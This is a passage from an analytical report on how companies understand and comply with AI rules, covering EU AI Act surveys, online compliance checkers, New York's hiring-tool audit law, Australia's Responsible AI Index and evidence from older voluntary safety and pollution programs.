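There are signs of the opposite error too. Of the companies that expected to be covered in 2025, 70% thought they ran at least one high-risk system, and only 2% thought they had none. Compared with all companies, including those that did not use AI, the first group comes to:

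0.24 × 0.70 ≈ 17%

That looks too high, given what Bitkom's respondents used AI for. Among the companies that used it, 88% did so in customer contact and 57% in marketing and communication, which are rarely high-risk. Only 14% used it in human resources and 12% in their own products. Even if every one of those uses were high-risk and no company had both, the share of all companies would be:

0.36 × (0.14 + 0.12) ≈ 9%

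Credit scoring and critical infrastructure would add some high-risk uses, and a few respondents may have counted systems they were still planning. But many companies had probably labeled tools high-risk that aren't. The 2026 respondents reported an average of two high-risk systems each, so the confusion seems to have persisted. Bitkom did not check the companies' classifications. It was also campaigning to postpone the high-risk rules by at least two years, and reports of widespread high-risk use helped its case.

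Some German companies that use AI seem to overlook the Act, while others seem to overestimate how much of it applies to them. Telling companies to take the Act more seriously would help only those that overlook it.

Confidence is an even worse guide than awareness to whether companies know which rules apply to them. In September 2025, Conga, which sells software for quotes and contracts, surveyed people in sales, legal and revenue roles. IT Brief UK reports that 82% of the German decision makers believed their organization was ready for the Act. A few weeks earlier, Bitkom had found that 41% of German companies were still checking whether the Act affected them or had not looked into it. If both figures described the same companies, at least 23% of them would have believed they were ready for a law without knowing whether it covered them. Respondents in the UK, where the Act is not domestic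 law, were the most confident, at 89%.

### Seeing the need and doing little

An Austrian survey provides the best evidence that companies can recognize a problem and still not act. The data company CRIF and the consultancy EY, which both sell help with such problems, ran it in mid-2025 with the events company Business Circle. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reports that 73% of companies saw a high or very high need to change their AI systems, but 64% had taken little or no action.

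The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of companies must have given both answers. That is about half of those that saw a high need. CRIF's conclusion that "companies underestimate the AI Act" poorly describes companies that say they have to make major changes.

The survey may not represent Austrian companies in general. For a 2024 survey on risk management, CRIF and the same two partners invited their own contacts (CRIF, 2024). If they did so again, the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most managers, and the survey would overstate the share that saw a high need.

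However, the results of the Dutch survey were similar. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 44% expected the Act to affect them, but almost none were taking measures.

Some of these companies may have been waiting for the rules to change, which turned out well for those with high-risk systems. Others may not have known how to begin. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects. The participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organizations often had no structured way to record its obligations or tell project teams about rule changes. The study is too small to show how common this is, but the problem it describes is a lack of capacity rather than concern.

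### Can a careful company find out?

Companies that do check may not get a clear answer. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft EU AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final Act is clearer in places, and the European Commission has since published draft guidelines with practical examples. But an ordinary company that uses AI does not have the specialists that appliedAI had to classify its systems.

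An ordinary deployer is more likely to try a free online checker. Tao and colleagues examined 12 of these tools, the most popular of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They entered six invented cases into each of the eight that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

All eight tools gave a risk level, but only four stated the user's role in their reports. This omission is serious for a deployer, because someone who learns only that a hiring program is high-risk may start on paperwork that is the maker's job or assume that the maker will handle everything. Across all 12 tools, only five covered the deployer duties in Article 26. The Commission's checker stated the user's role but, by the researchers' count, did not cover those duties.

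The answers were often vague as well. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified, since how the law applies often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. But the reports often failed to state which fact was missing and how the answer depended on it, as a good report would.

Some tools also gave wrong answers. One treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. Users with other kinds of real-time biometric systems had to deny using the technology to continue. A chatbot-based checker wrongly classified one system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether a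 user's answers made sense.

The study covers tools selected in September 2025, so some will have improved, and newer AI models probably make fewer of these mistakes. It also didn't test whether real companies act on the tools' results. But a company that used one in good faith could have formed a new mistaken belief about which rules applied to it.

Companies have trouble determining their roles outside the checkers too. In comments on a German bill to enforce the Act, the industry federation BDI said that companies, especially small ones, are unsure whether they count as providers or deployers. BDI lobbies for its members, but its complaint fits the haulage example, where a company's role depends on whose name is on the program and what the company uses it for.

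### New York's hiring law

The best evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether an AI rule covers them comes from New York City. Since 5 July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers hire or promote people. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

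An independent auditor has to compare how the tool treats people of different races and genders. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7, which is below the 0.8 that American employers commonly use as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

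The study does not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, which the city defines narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule the other factors. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

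Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the program's score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each. It does not apply to one that gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, and never lets the score overrule the rest. Nobody outside the company can see the weights. Such differences are less likely under the EU's approach, because ranking applicants normally counts as high-risk however much weight the ranking gets.

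The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which amount to very different things:

| Why the students may have found nothing | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No error |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Scope error |
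| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | A correct judgment, a scope error or deliberate avoidance |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Lack of capacity |
| It had an audit but keeps the result private to limit its legal risk | A deliberate choice |
| It had an audit and notifies applicants by email or post | Compliance with the duty to notify |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly compliance |

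The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If 30% did (117 employers), the 18 audits would put compliance at 15%. If only 5% did (about 20 employers), compliance would be about 90%. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in hiring, which makes the lower compliance rate more plausible, but they don't measure how many tools meet the city's narrow definition.

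Keeping quiet could also be cheaper. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor result would help the plaintiffs. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Either the audited tools were mostly fair by that measure, or employers with worse results did not publish them.

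### What the state's auditors found

Employers faced little risk of enforcement by the city in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

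*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The post also reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years, and that it correctly routed three of the 12 test calls auditors made to complain about automated hiring tools.

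If the city's one finding was among the 17, the city detected about 6% of the problems at the companies it examined. Its chance of detecting a problem at a company it never examined was close to zero. So an employer that ignored the law because it expected no penalty was right that a penalty was unlikely, whether or not it believed the law applied to it.

The 17 problems don't show how many of the 32 companies fell short, because one company can have several. They also don't solve the problem of null compliance. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A scope error would be hardest to see in those cases.

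The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers complied. Applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. A law that relies on complaints is therefore least effective against employers that don't disclose their use of the software.

Enforcement of Local Law 144 may now be becoming more likely. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city plans to adopt most of the state auditors' recommendations, and DLA Piper warns employers to expect stricter enforcement. Both firms advise employers, so they benefit from such warnings, but an employer that still relies on the city's enforcement record up to 2025 could be making a consequence error.

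The blog post with the audit figures also says that most companies using such tools for New York jobs "have no idea" that the law applies to them. Neither the students nor the auditors' published figures measured what companies know. The city could find out fairly cheaply, because New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The researchers could ask employers whether they think Local Law 144 covers them, then check the answers by asking which tools they use and how much weight the scores carry.

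European researchers will face a similar problem after December 2027. Cooley notes that a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk class will still have to register its system in an EU database. New York's law requires no such record. But private companies that merely use a high-risk system won't have to register. They will have to tell job applicants when they use one, so students could again pose as job seekers and count the notices. A missing notice could still mean that the employer uses no AI, that its system is too old for the rules to cover, or that nobody there knows the rules exist.

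## Do companies that use AI have the safety practices they report?

No regulator inspects companies to see whether they follow a voluntary standard, so most of what outsiders know about companies' AI safety practices comes from surveys. One of the most detailed is the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant runs in Australia with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. Organizations report both how well they think they manage AI and which specific practices they have, so readers can compare the two.

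### How the Index works

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people from an online panel of business respondents in April and early May 2025, using a 15-minute questionnaire. All of them helped decide AI strategy at an organization with at least 20 employees that used AI or was introducing it.

The questionnaire listed 45 practices, such as setting up a risk committee or testing AI systems regularly. An organization earned two points for each practice it had implemented and one for each it planned. Fifth Quadrant divided the practices into five areas, gave each area equal weight and converted the total to a score out of 100. The average score was 43.

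Because planned practices earn points, the scores overstate what organizations have implemented. An organization that had planned all 45 practices but implemented none would score 50, placing it in the second-highest of four groups, called "Implementing". On average, organizations had implemented about 14 practices, or 32% of the list, so roughly 11 of the 43 points in the average score came from plans.

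The list follows Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government published in September 2024. The standard had ten "guardrails", including risk management, testing, human oversight and supply chain transparency. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced them with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. The new guidance is more prescriptive and puts more emphasis on reviewing AI systems once they are in use.

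### Were only 29% of businesses right?

The Index's survey from the previous year found that 78% of Australian businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right only 29% of the time. Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced the result in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*.

Nobody had inspected these businesses. For Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), 413 decision makers answered questions, and both percentages come from their answers. Fifth Quadrant took eight statements about an organization's AI and paired each with one practice:

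| Statement | Agreed | Practice paired with it | Had implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our AI's benefits to people and the environment outweigh the costs | 77% | Assessing the impact on them | 26% |
| Our AI is human-centred | 82% | Assessing human rights risks | 22% |
| We have robust processes against unfair treatment | 69% | Choosing suitable measures of fairness | 35% |
| Our AI complies with privacy and security rules | 84% | Reporting security vulnerabilities | 31% |
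| We design our AI to be safe | 82% | Assessing safety risks | 37% |
| We can explain how our algorithms work | 76% | Publishing the systems' limitations | 29% |
| People can challenge our AI's use or results | 73% | Offering recourse to people it harms | 30% |
| Our leaders can be held accountable for AI | 79% | Clearly designating who is responsible | 27% |

The 78% is the average of the "agreed" column, and the 29% is the average of the last column. The 29% is therefore a share of all the organizations, not of those that agreed. If every organization with a practice also agreed with the matching statement, the share of those agreeing that had the practice would be:

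0.29 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 37%

Even that would not show how many were correct, because several practices are poor tests of the statements. An organization that has found no security vulnerabilities has none to report, yet it may comply fully with privacy law. In the same survey, 43% said they gave users the necessary information about how their personal data was used. This practice is closer to what a privacy law requires, and using it as the test would cut the gap for the privacy statement from 53 percentage points to 41. A test can also be too easy, since an organization can choose a measure of fairness and still treat people unfairly.

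The 2025 survey provides a better test because two of its questions are almost the same. In the first, 80% of organizations agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or results of their AI. In the second, only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. At least 44% of organizations therefore reported a timely process but not a formal one.

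Some companies may have had an informal process, such as an email address for complaints. People also tend to agree with flattering statements and may skip items on a long list of practices. But the gap is large, and it does not depend on comparing loosely related items.

The people who published the 2024 result stood to benefit from it. The government released its voluntary standard and proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI on the day of the minister's announcement. Fifth Quadrant sells help with responsible AI, as do many consultancies that publish similar surveys, so their headline figures need the same scrutiny as Veritas's figures on the GDPR.

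### How large is the gap on human oversight?

In 2025 Fifth Quadrant asked organizations to rate their performance on most of the guardrails from 0 to 10, and counted a rating of 8 or more as high confidence. On human oversight, 58% were highly confident that people could effectively control the AI or step in when it made errors, but only 23% had implemented oversight and control measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems. Fifth Quadrant reports this 35-point gap as the largest in the survey.

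Another practice on the list matches the confidence question better. Thirty-seven percent said they had mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, so the gap in this comparison is 21 points.

If no organization had both practices, 60% would have had at least one, which could include every confident organization. A large overlap is much more likely, since an organization that has one kind of oversight will often have the other. But the published totals don't show how many confident organizations had neither.

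The choice of pairing can also make a gap look too small. Fifth Quadrant reports a gap of only 10 points for the compliance guardrail, partly because it uses the most common practice on the list, documenting how the AI was developed. On a confidence question about keeping structured records, 52% gave themselves a high rating, but only 32% said they kept such records of how they used AI, a gap of 20 points.

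The 33-point gap between confidence and practice that Fifth Quadrant reports for testing and monitoring appears to be a mistake. The confidence figures were 54% and 56%, and the figures for the matching practices were 34% and 31%, so the average gap is about 22 points. When each confidence figure is paired with the closest matching practice, the gaps for human oversight, record keeping and testing are all about 20 points.

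Informal habits may explain part of what remains. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports on a monthly survey of small and medium-sized Australian businesses. About half of those using AI checked its output before it affected customers. A manager whose staff read every email a chatbot drafts has real control over the chatbot's output, but might not call this a "specific oversight and control measure". Fewer businesses told customers about their use of AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns. Fifth Quadrant also runs this survey, and nobody checks the answers.

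### A score of 16 and a rating of 6.5

The Index's least mature group, called "Emerging", made up 17% of organizations in 2025. Its members had implemented four or five of the 45 practices on average, and their mean score was 16 out of 100. Yet they rated their ability to design and build a responsible AI system at 6.5 out of 10, down from 6.8 for the same group a year earlier.

The most mature group's score of 81 was five times as high, but its self-rating of 8.0 was only 1.5 points higher. An organization's rating of its own capability is therefore a poor guide to how many practices it has.

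The low score and the high rating can both be accurate, because an organization can be capable of something it hasn't done yet. About 27% of the Emerging group was still introducing AI, compared with 16% of the whole sample. Some organizations may also be in the group because the respondent rushed through the list or didn't know what colleagues had done.

In the Emerging group, 40% were highly confident that people could control the AI or step in, but only 17% had mechanisms for intervening in critical decisions. So at least 23% of the group was highly confident without having such a mechanism.

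Fifth Quadrant later put a version of the Index online for any organization to use, and the nearly 250 that assessed themselves were less overconfident than the panel. Their average score was 44, almost the same as the panel's, but they rated their ability to use AI responsibly at an average of 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 in the panel. Fifth Quadrant concludes that these organizations "are not overstating their progress".

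People who look for a self-assessment tool probably suspect they have work to do, and they gain little by flattering themselves in a report written for their own use. The lower rating is also more notable because the question was slightly different: it asked about using AI responsibly, which is easier than designing and building a responsible system.

The two samples' averages match partly by chance, although Fifth Quadrant takes the match as a sign that 44 is a fair estimate for the whole country. The samples were quite different. Among organizations that used the online tool, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% of the panel. More of the tool's users were in the lowest group (31%, against 17%), and more were in the highest (21%, against 12%). Both samples did badly on oversight measures for autonomous systems, which only 17% of the tool's users had.

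### Who checks the vendor's claims?

Of all 45 practices in the 2025 survey, the least common was assessing a vendor's claims about how well its AI performs. Only 21% had done this, although 67% used AI systems made by outside vendors. Even if every organization that assessed a vendor's claims was using a vendor's system, the share of users that had done so would be at most:

0.21 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 31%

The 2024 figures, 18% and 62%, give almost the same result. That year, another 13% of organizations planned to assess vendors' claims, and the other 69% did not. In 2025, only half of the most mature group had assessed them.

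This is good evidence that a safety practice is rare, but not that organizations misjudge their own practices. Fifth Quadrant left supply chain transparency out of its confidence questions, so we don't know whether organizations thought they were checking their vendors properly. Some may know they haven't checked and accept the risk, while others may assume the vendor has taken care of everything, as many firms did with their cloud providers under the GDPR.

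The missing check matters more for some uses than for others. A company can learn a lot about a writing assistant by trying it for a week, but it can't tell that way whether a hiring program treats men and women equally. Companies may also rely on an independent audit or a contract that makes the vendor pay for failures, neither of which was on the list.

Checking may also be hard even for people with technical skills. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied software developers who build products on AI models that others trained. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents.

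The developers were generally well aware of risks such as leaked data, biased output and misuse, but their precautions were often inadequate. This was especially true while they were preparing a project and choosing a model, when they would need to examine the supplier's claims. The main obstacle was a lack of concrete guidance, and poor documentation of the models added to the difficulty.

Another warning about AI risks would therefore be of little use to these developers. A company that only buys finished software usually knows less about AI and has less access to the model. However, the study is small and does not show how common these problems are among ordinary buyers.

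### Can 36% have the ISO standard in place?

The comparisons so far measure organizations' confidence against the practices they report, on the assumption that those reports are accurate. But organizations may also overstate their practices. The question about published standards is a way to test this.

In 2025, 36% of organizations said they had the "ISO – AI Management System Standard" in place, and 33% said the same of Australia's voluntary standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI, including risk assessments, and lists 38 controls, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An organization can follow the standard without being certified, or pay an accredited body for a certificate, which typically lasts three years with a yearly audit.

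In the sample, 36% is about 150 organizations. ISO keeps no official worldwide count of certificates for this standard. NovelVista, a training company, gives an industry estimate of about 350 certified organizations worldwide by mid-2026, and ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimates fewer than 500 in early 2026. If those estimates are roughly right, very few of the 150 organizations in this one Australian survey can have been certified, since 150 is at least 30% of the worldwide total about a year later.

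Both estimates come from companies that sell help with the standard, and they could be far off. But certificates were certainly scarce. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, calls the evidence of adoption thin. By comparison, the older ISO standard for information security had 96,709 certificates in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

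A company may have the practices it reports even if it has no certificate. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the supply chain company TVS SCS UK built its AI management system. The company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with the standards it already followed for security, quality and safety, then worked on what was missing. A company can do this before hiring a certifier, or without hiring one.

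The survey's other answers are harder to reconcile with the claim. The standard's controls cover roles and responsibilities, but only 25% of organizations reported clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI. So at least 11% of the sample, or about three in ten of the organizations that made that claim, did so without reporting such roles.

In the Emerging group, 20% of organizations claimed to have the ISO standard in place. Organizations in this group can have implemented at most about 15 of the 45 practices, because any more would have put them in the next group. The standard's requirements are not identical to the 45 practices, but an organization that had actually implemented the standard should have scored higher.

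Respondents may have understood "in place" loosely. Some had perhaps read the standard or started work on it, and others may have confused it with the ISO standard for information security. Their answers in 2024 also suggest that people overstated what they knew or had done. Within about four months of the standard's publication, 68% said they had known of it before the survey. The question told them that ISO had released such a standard, which made it easy to say yes.

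Fifth Quadrant could measure this kind of overclaiming by adding an invented standard to the list. If 15% of respondents said they had it in place, the 36% figure would need a large correction.

Even the figure for the most widely reported practice looks doubtful. In 2025, 49% of organizations said they kept comprehensive documentation of how their AI was developed, including its data sources, model architecture and training. But only 34% developed AI themselves and 18% hired a company to develop it for them, so at most 52% had a development process of their own to document. Either nearly all of them kept full records, or some organizations that only bought AI also said yes, perhaps counting the vendor's documents.

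### What would an outside check find?

Academic research on these practices also relies mostly on what people say. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

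The review found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more routine and professional, and more companies had adopted guidelines and software tools for it. But the people doing the work often lacked training, support from their organization and tools that suited their products. The lack of training matches the Australian survey, in which only 24% of organizations required training for people who develop or deploy AI.

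Interviewees have less reason than executives to present their company favourably, and many do the work themselves. Their accounts suggest that many practices are missing because companies lack the capacity for them. But these accounts come mainly from the United States and Europe, and from people who work on AI directly. A company that only buys AI may have no such person to interview.

Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have been required to publish a statement on how they use AI. A report led by University of Sydney researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little useful information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The agencies had a clear duty to publish, so this finding can't be applied directly to companies following voluntary standards.

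The same method would work for at least one practice in the Index. In 2025, 25% of organizations, or about 105 in the sample, said they had publicly reported the limitations of their AI systems and what people should and should not use them for. Fifth Quadrant could ask each organization for a link to that information. If an organization couldn't supply one, that would be much clearer evidence of overclaiming than any difference between two survey answers.

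## What would lead companies that use AI to adopt safety practices voluntarily?

It is too early to know how many companies will adopt voluntary AI standards or what difference the standards will make. Few eligible companies joined older voluntary schemes in computer security and pollution control, and joining did not always change what a company did.

### How many companies join?

Cyber Essentials, a certificate the British government introduced in 2014, covers basic security in five areas, including firewalls, malware protection and prompt software updates. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), belongs to the same series as the survey that measured awareness of the GDPR. Of the 2,112 businesses surveyed, 17% had heard of the certificate and 5% held it, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses, 64% had heard of it and 35%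 held it.

If every holder had heard of the certificate, the share of aware businesses that held it was:

All businesses: 0.05 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 29%

Large businesses: 0.35 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 55%

About seven in ten of the businesses that know about the certificate don't have it. If all the others were told about it and responded in the same way, uptake would rise to 29%. They would probably adopt it at a lower rate, because the businesses most interested in security have already heard of it.

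Safety practices can be more common than the certificates for them. In the same survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, so at least 19% reported the controls but had no certificate. An assessor might find gaps in some of these businesses' controls, while other businesses may see no reason to pay for proof of what they already do.

Many businesses also have little to gain from Cyber Essentials. Among those that had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. Surveys of this size rarely capture the very large losses that would justify more caution. Still, a small business that ignores the scheme may have judged its exposure correctly.

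Among businesses in the survey that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans. Some of these plans will probably run late, as many companies' GDPR plans did. Practices can also lapse. The share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber security risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year.

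### Do members behave differently?

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year. The program did not require an outside check, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

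King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program by following 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies in the program polluted more than others to begin with and improved no faster. Some of the statistical models showed members improving more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. The data are therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm.

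The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups would miss part of the benefit.

The program looks better in research on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants each year, or 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66. The gap illustrates how hard it is to separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of company that joins.

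Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without reducing emissions. An accident injures a plant's own workers and destroys its equipment, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. A voluntary scheme may therefore work best when it helps companies avoid their own losses. If so, companies that use AI would be more willing to stop a chatbot from leaking their trade secrets than to protect job applicants from unfair rejection.

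### A program that met its target

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program in 1991, asking companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed for national reductions of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* reports that releases and transfers fell 55% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out, and the main reward for taking part was good publicity.

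The EPA wrote to chief executives, starting with the 600 companies that released the most pollution. Later rounds of invitations went to about 7,500 more (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). Roughly 1,300 companies joined, or 16% of those invited, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. A voluntary program with low uptake can therefore cover most of a problem if the companies that contribute most to it join.

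Researchers disagree about whether the program caused the fall. Some of the fall happened before EPA sent its first letter. Vidovic and Khanna put the decline between 1991 and 1995 at 47%. Together with EPA's total of 55%, their figure implies that emissions had already fallen about 15% by 1991 (0.45 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.85).

Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined EPA's voluntary 33/50 program. Only some of the plants had also made their own commitment to EPA, and that commitment made no detectable difference to their emissions. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found instead that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than the others.

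The two studies used different comparison groups. If a chief executive's promise led every plant in the company to cut emissions, Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference between plants even though the program had worked. Bi and Khanna also included plants whose parent companies had not joined, so their comparison could detect more of that effect. But it is also more likely to attribute to the program emissions cuts that companies would have made anyway.

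This problem affects most research on voluntary schemes. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate what such programs achieve. Besides EPA's letter, green marketing and the fear of liability also played a part in companies' decisions to join 33/50, according to earlier studies that Innes and Sam (2008) summarize.

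Federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined a voluntary program, so there is data for debating what those programs achieved. Few companies that use AI publish anything comparable about the errors their AI systems make.

### Where companies drop out

Before a company adopts a standard voluntarily, its managers have to know that the standard exists, think that it concerns them, see that they fall short, and decide to act. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 companies that use AI, 50% know a standard, 40% of those think it concerns them, 40% of those see a shortfall, and 50% of those act:

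1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40

Suppose also that 90% of the companies that think the standard applies to them fall short of it, and that an outside check would convince them that they do.

| | Know the standard | Think it concerns them | See a shortfall | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 500 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Everyone knows the standard | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 80 |
| Outside check | 500 | 200 | 180 | 90 |
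| Both | 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 180 |

A perfect awareness campaign doubles the number of companies that act, from 40 to 80, and an outside check does slightly better. Both together raise the number to 180. The other 820 companies still do nothing, including 600 that think the standard doesn't concern them, a belief that neither remedy changes.

Some of those 600 may be right. A company that uses AI only to draft advertisements has little use for a standard on hiring software. A remedy should reach the companies that are wrong, and a count of adopters doesn't show whether it has.

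The example also favors awareness campaigns by assuming that companies that have just heard of a standard respond like those that already knew it. In practice, many companies that hear about guidance do not act on it. In the British survey, 58% of businesses recalled at least one piece of government guidance on cyber security. Of those, 38% said they had changed something as a result, and 46% said they had done nothing.

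### Telling a company about its own problem

A direct notice can correct a scope error and a gap error at once, because it names a fault in the company's own systems. Researchers tested such notices in 2014 on Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used software for secure internet connections. The flaw let attackers read a server's memory, which could contain encryption keys. In the experiment, which covered 150,000 machines, notices increased patching by nearly 50%.

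That is a relative increase. If 20 in 100 owners would have patched their machines anyway, the notice would raise the number to about 30 and leave 70 machines vulnerable. Heartbleed was already in the news around the world, so many of these owners must have heard of it. The result suggests that a message about their own machine can prompt some owners to act when general publicity has not.

Later attempts reached few people. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, and only 5.8% arrived. When an owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Multiplying the two gives:

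0.058 × 0.40 ≈ 2.3%

Only about one report in 43 reached an owner and led to a fix. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still open to attack. The notified sites did only marginally better than a control group.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, add that even when a message is delivered, owners may mistrust it or think the problem unimportant. In another experiment, messages worked best when they went directly to a website's registered contact and included detailed information.

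Outsiders can scan a company's website for flaws, but they can't see whether the company uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's vendor can often see this, or could ask. The vendor also has the customer's address, and its messages are easier to trust because the two already do business. Businesses already rely on such suppliers for advice. In the British survey, 27% named consultants or IT providers as a source of information on cyber security, while 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's expert body.

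A vendor could therefore send a notice when a customer starts using a general tool for a sensitive purpose, explaining which safety practices are appropriate for that use. But vendors may not want to alarm their customers. The effect of a single notice may also fade, as that of the tax letters in Uruguay partly did by the second year.

### Self-assessments and audits

The Australian government promotes the online version of the Responsible AI Index. According to *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, the tool rates a company's practices, compares them with those of similar companies and suggests what to improve next. In principle, the tool could correct a gap error, and its comparison could correct a manager's belief that the company is safer than its peers.

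But the tool's results depend on honest and well-informed answers, and companies that don't suspect a problem are unlikely to use it. The online checkers for the AI Act have the same limits. To find out whether the tool works, Fifth Quadrant could contact the companies that used it a year later and compare them with similar companies that did not.

An outside auditor can check a company's claims independently. King and Lenox proposed that voluntary schemes may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. Their example was the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body twice shared its assessment of a company with the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a later summary of King's research from the Tuck School of Business, reports that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance.

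Responsible Care later tested this idea by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions.

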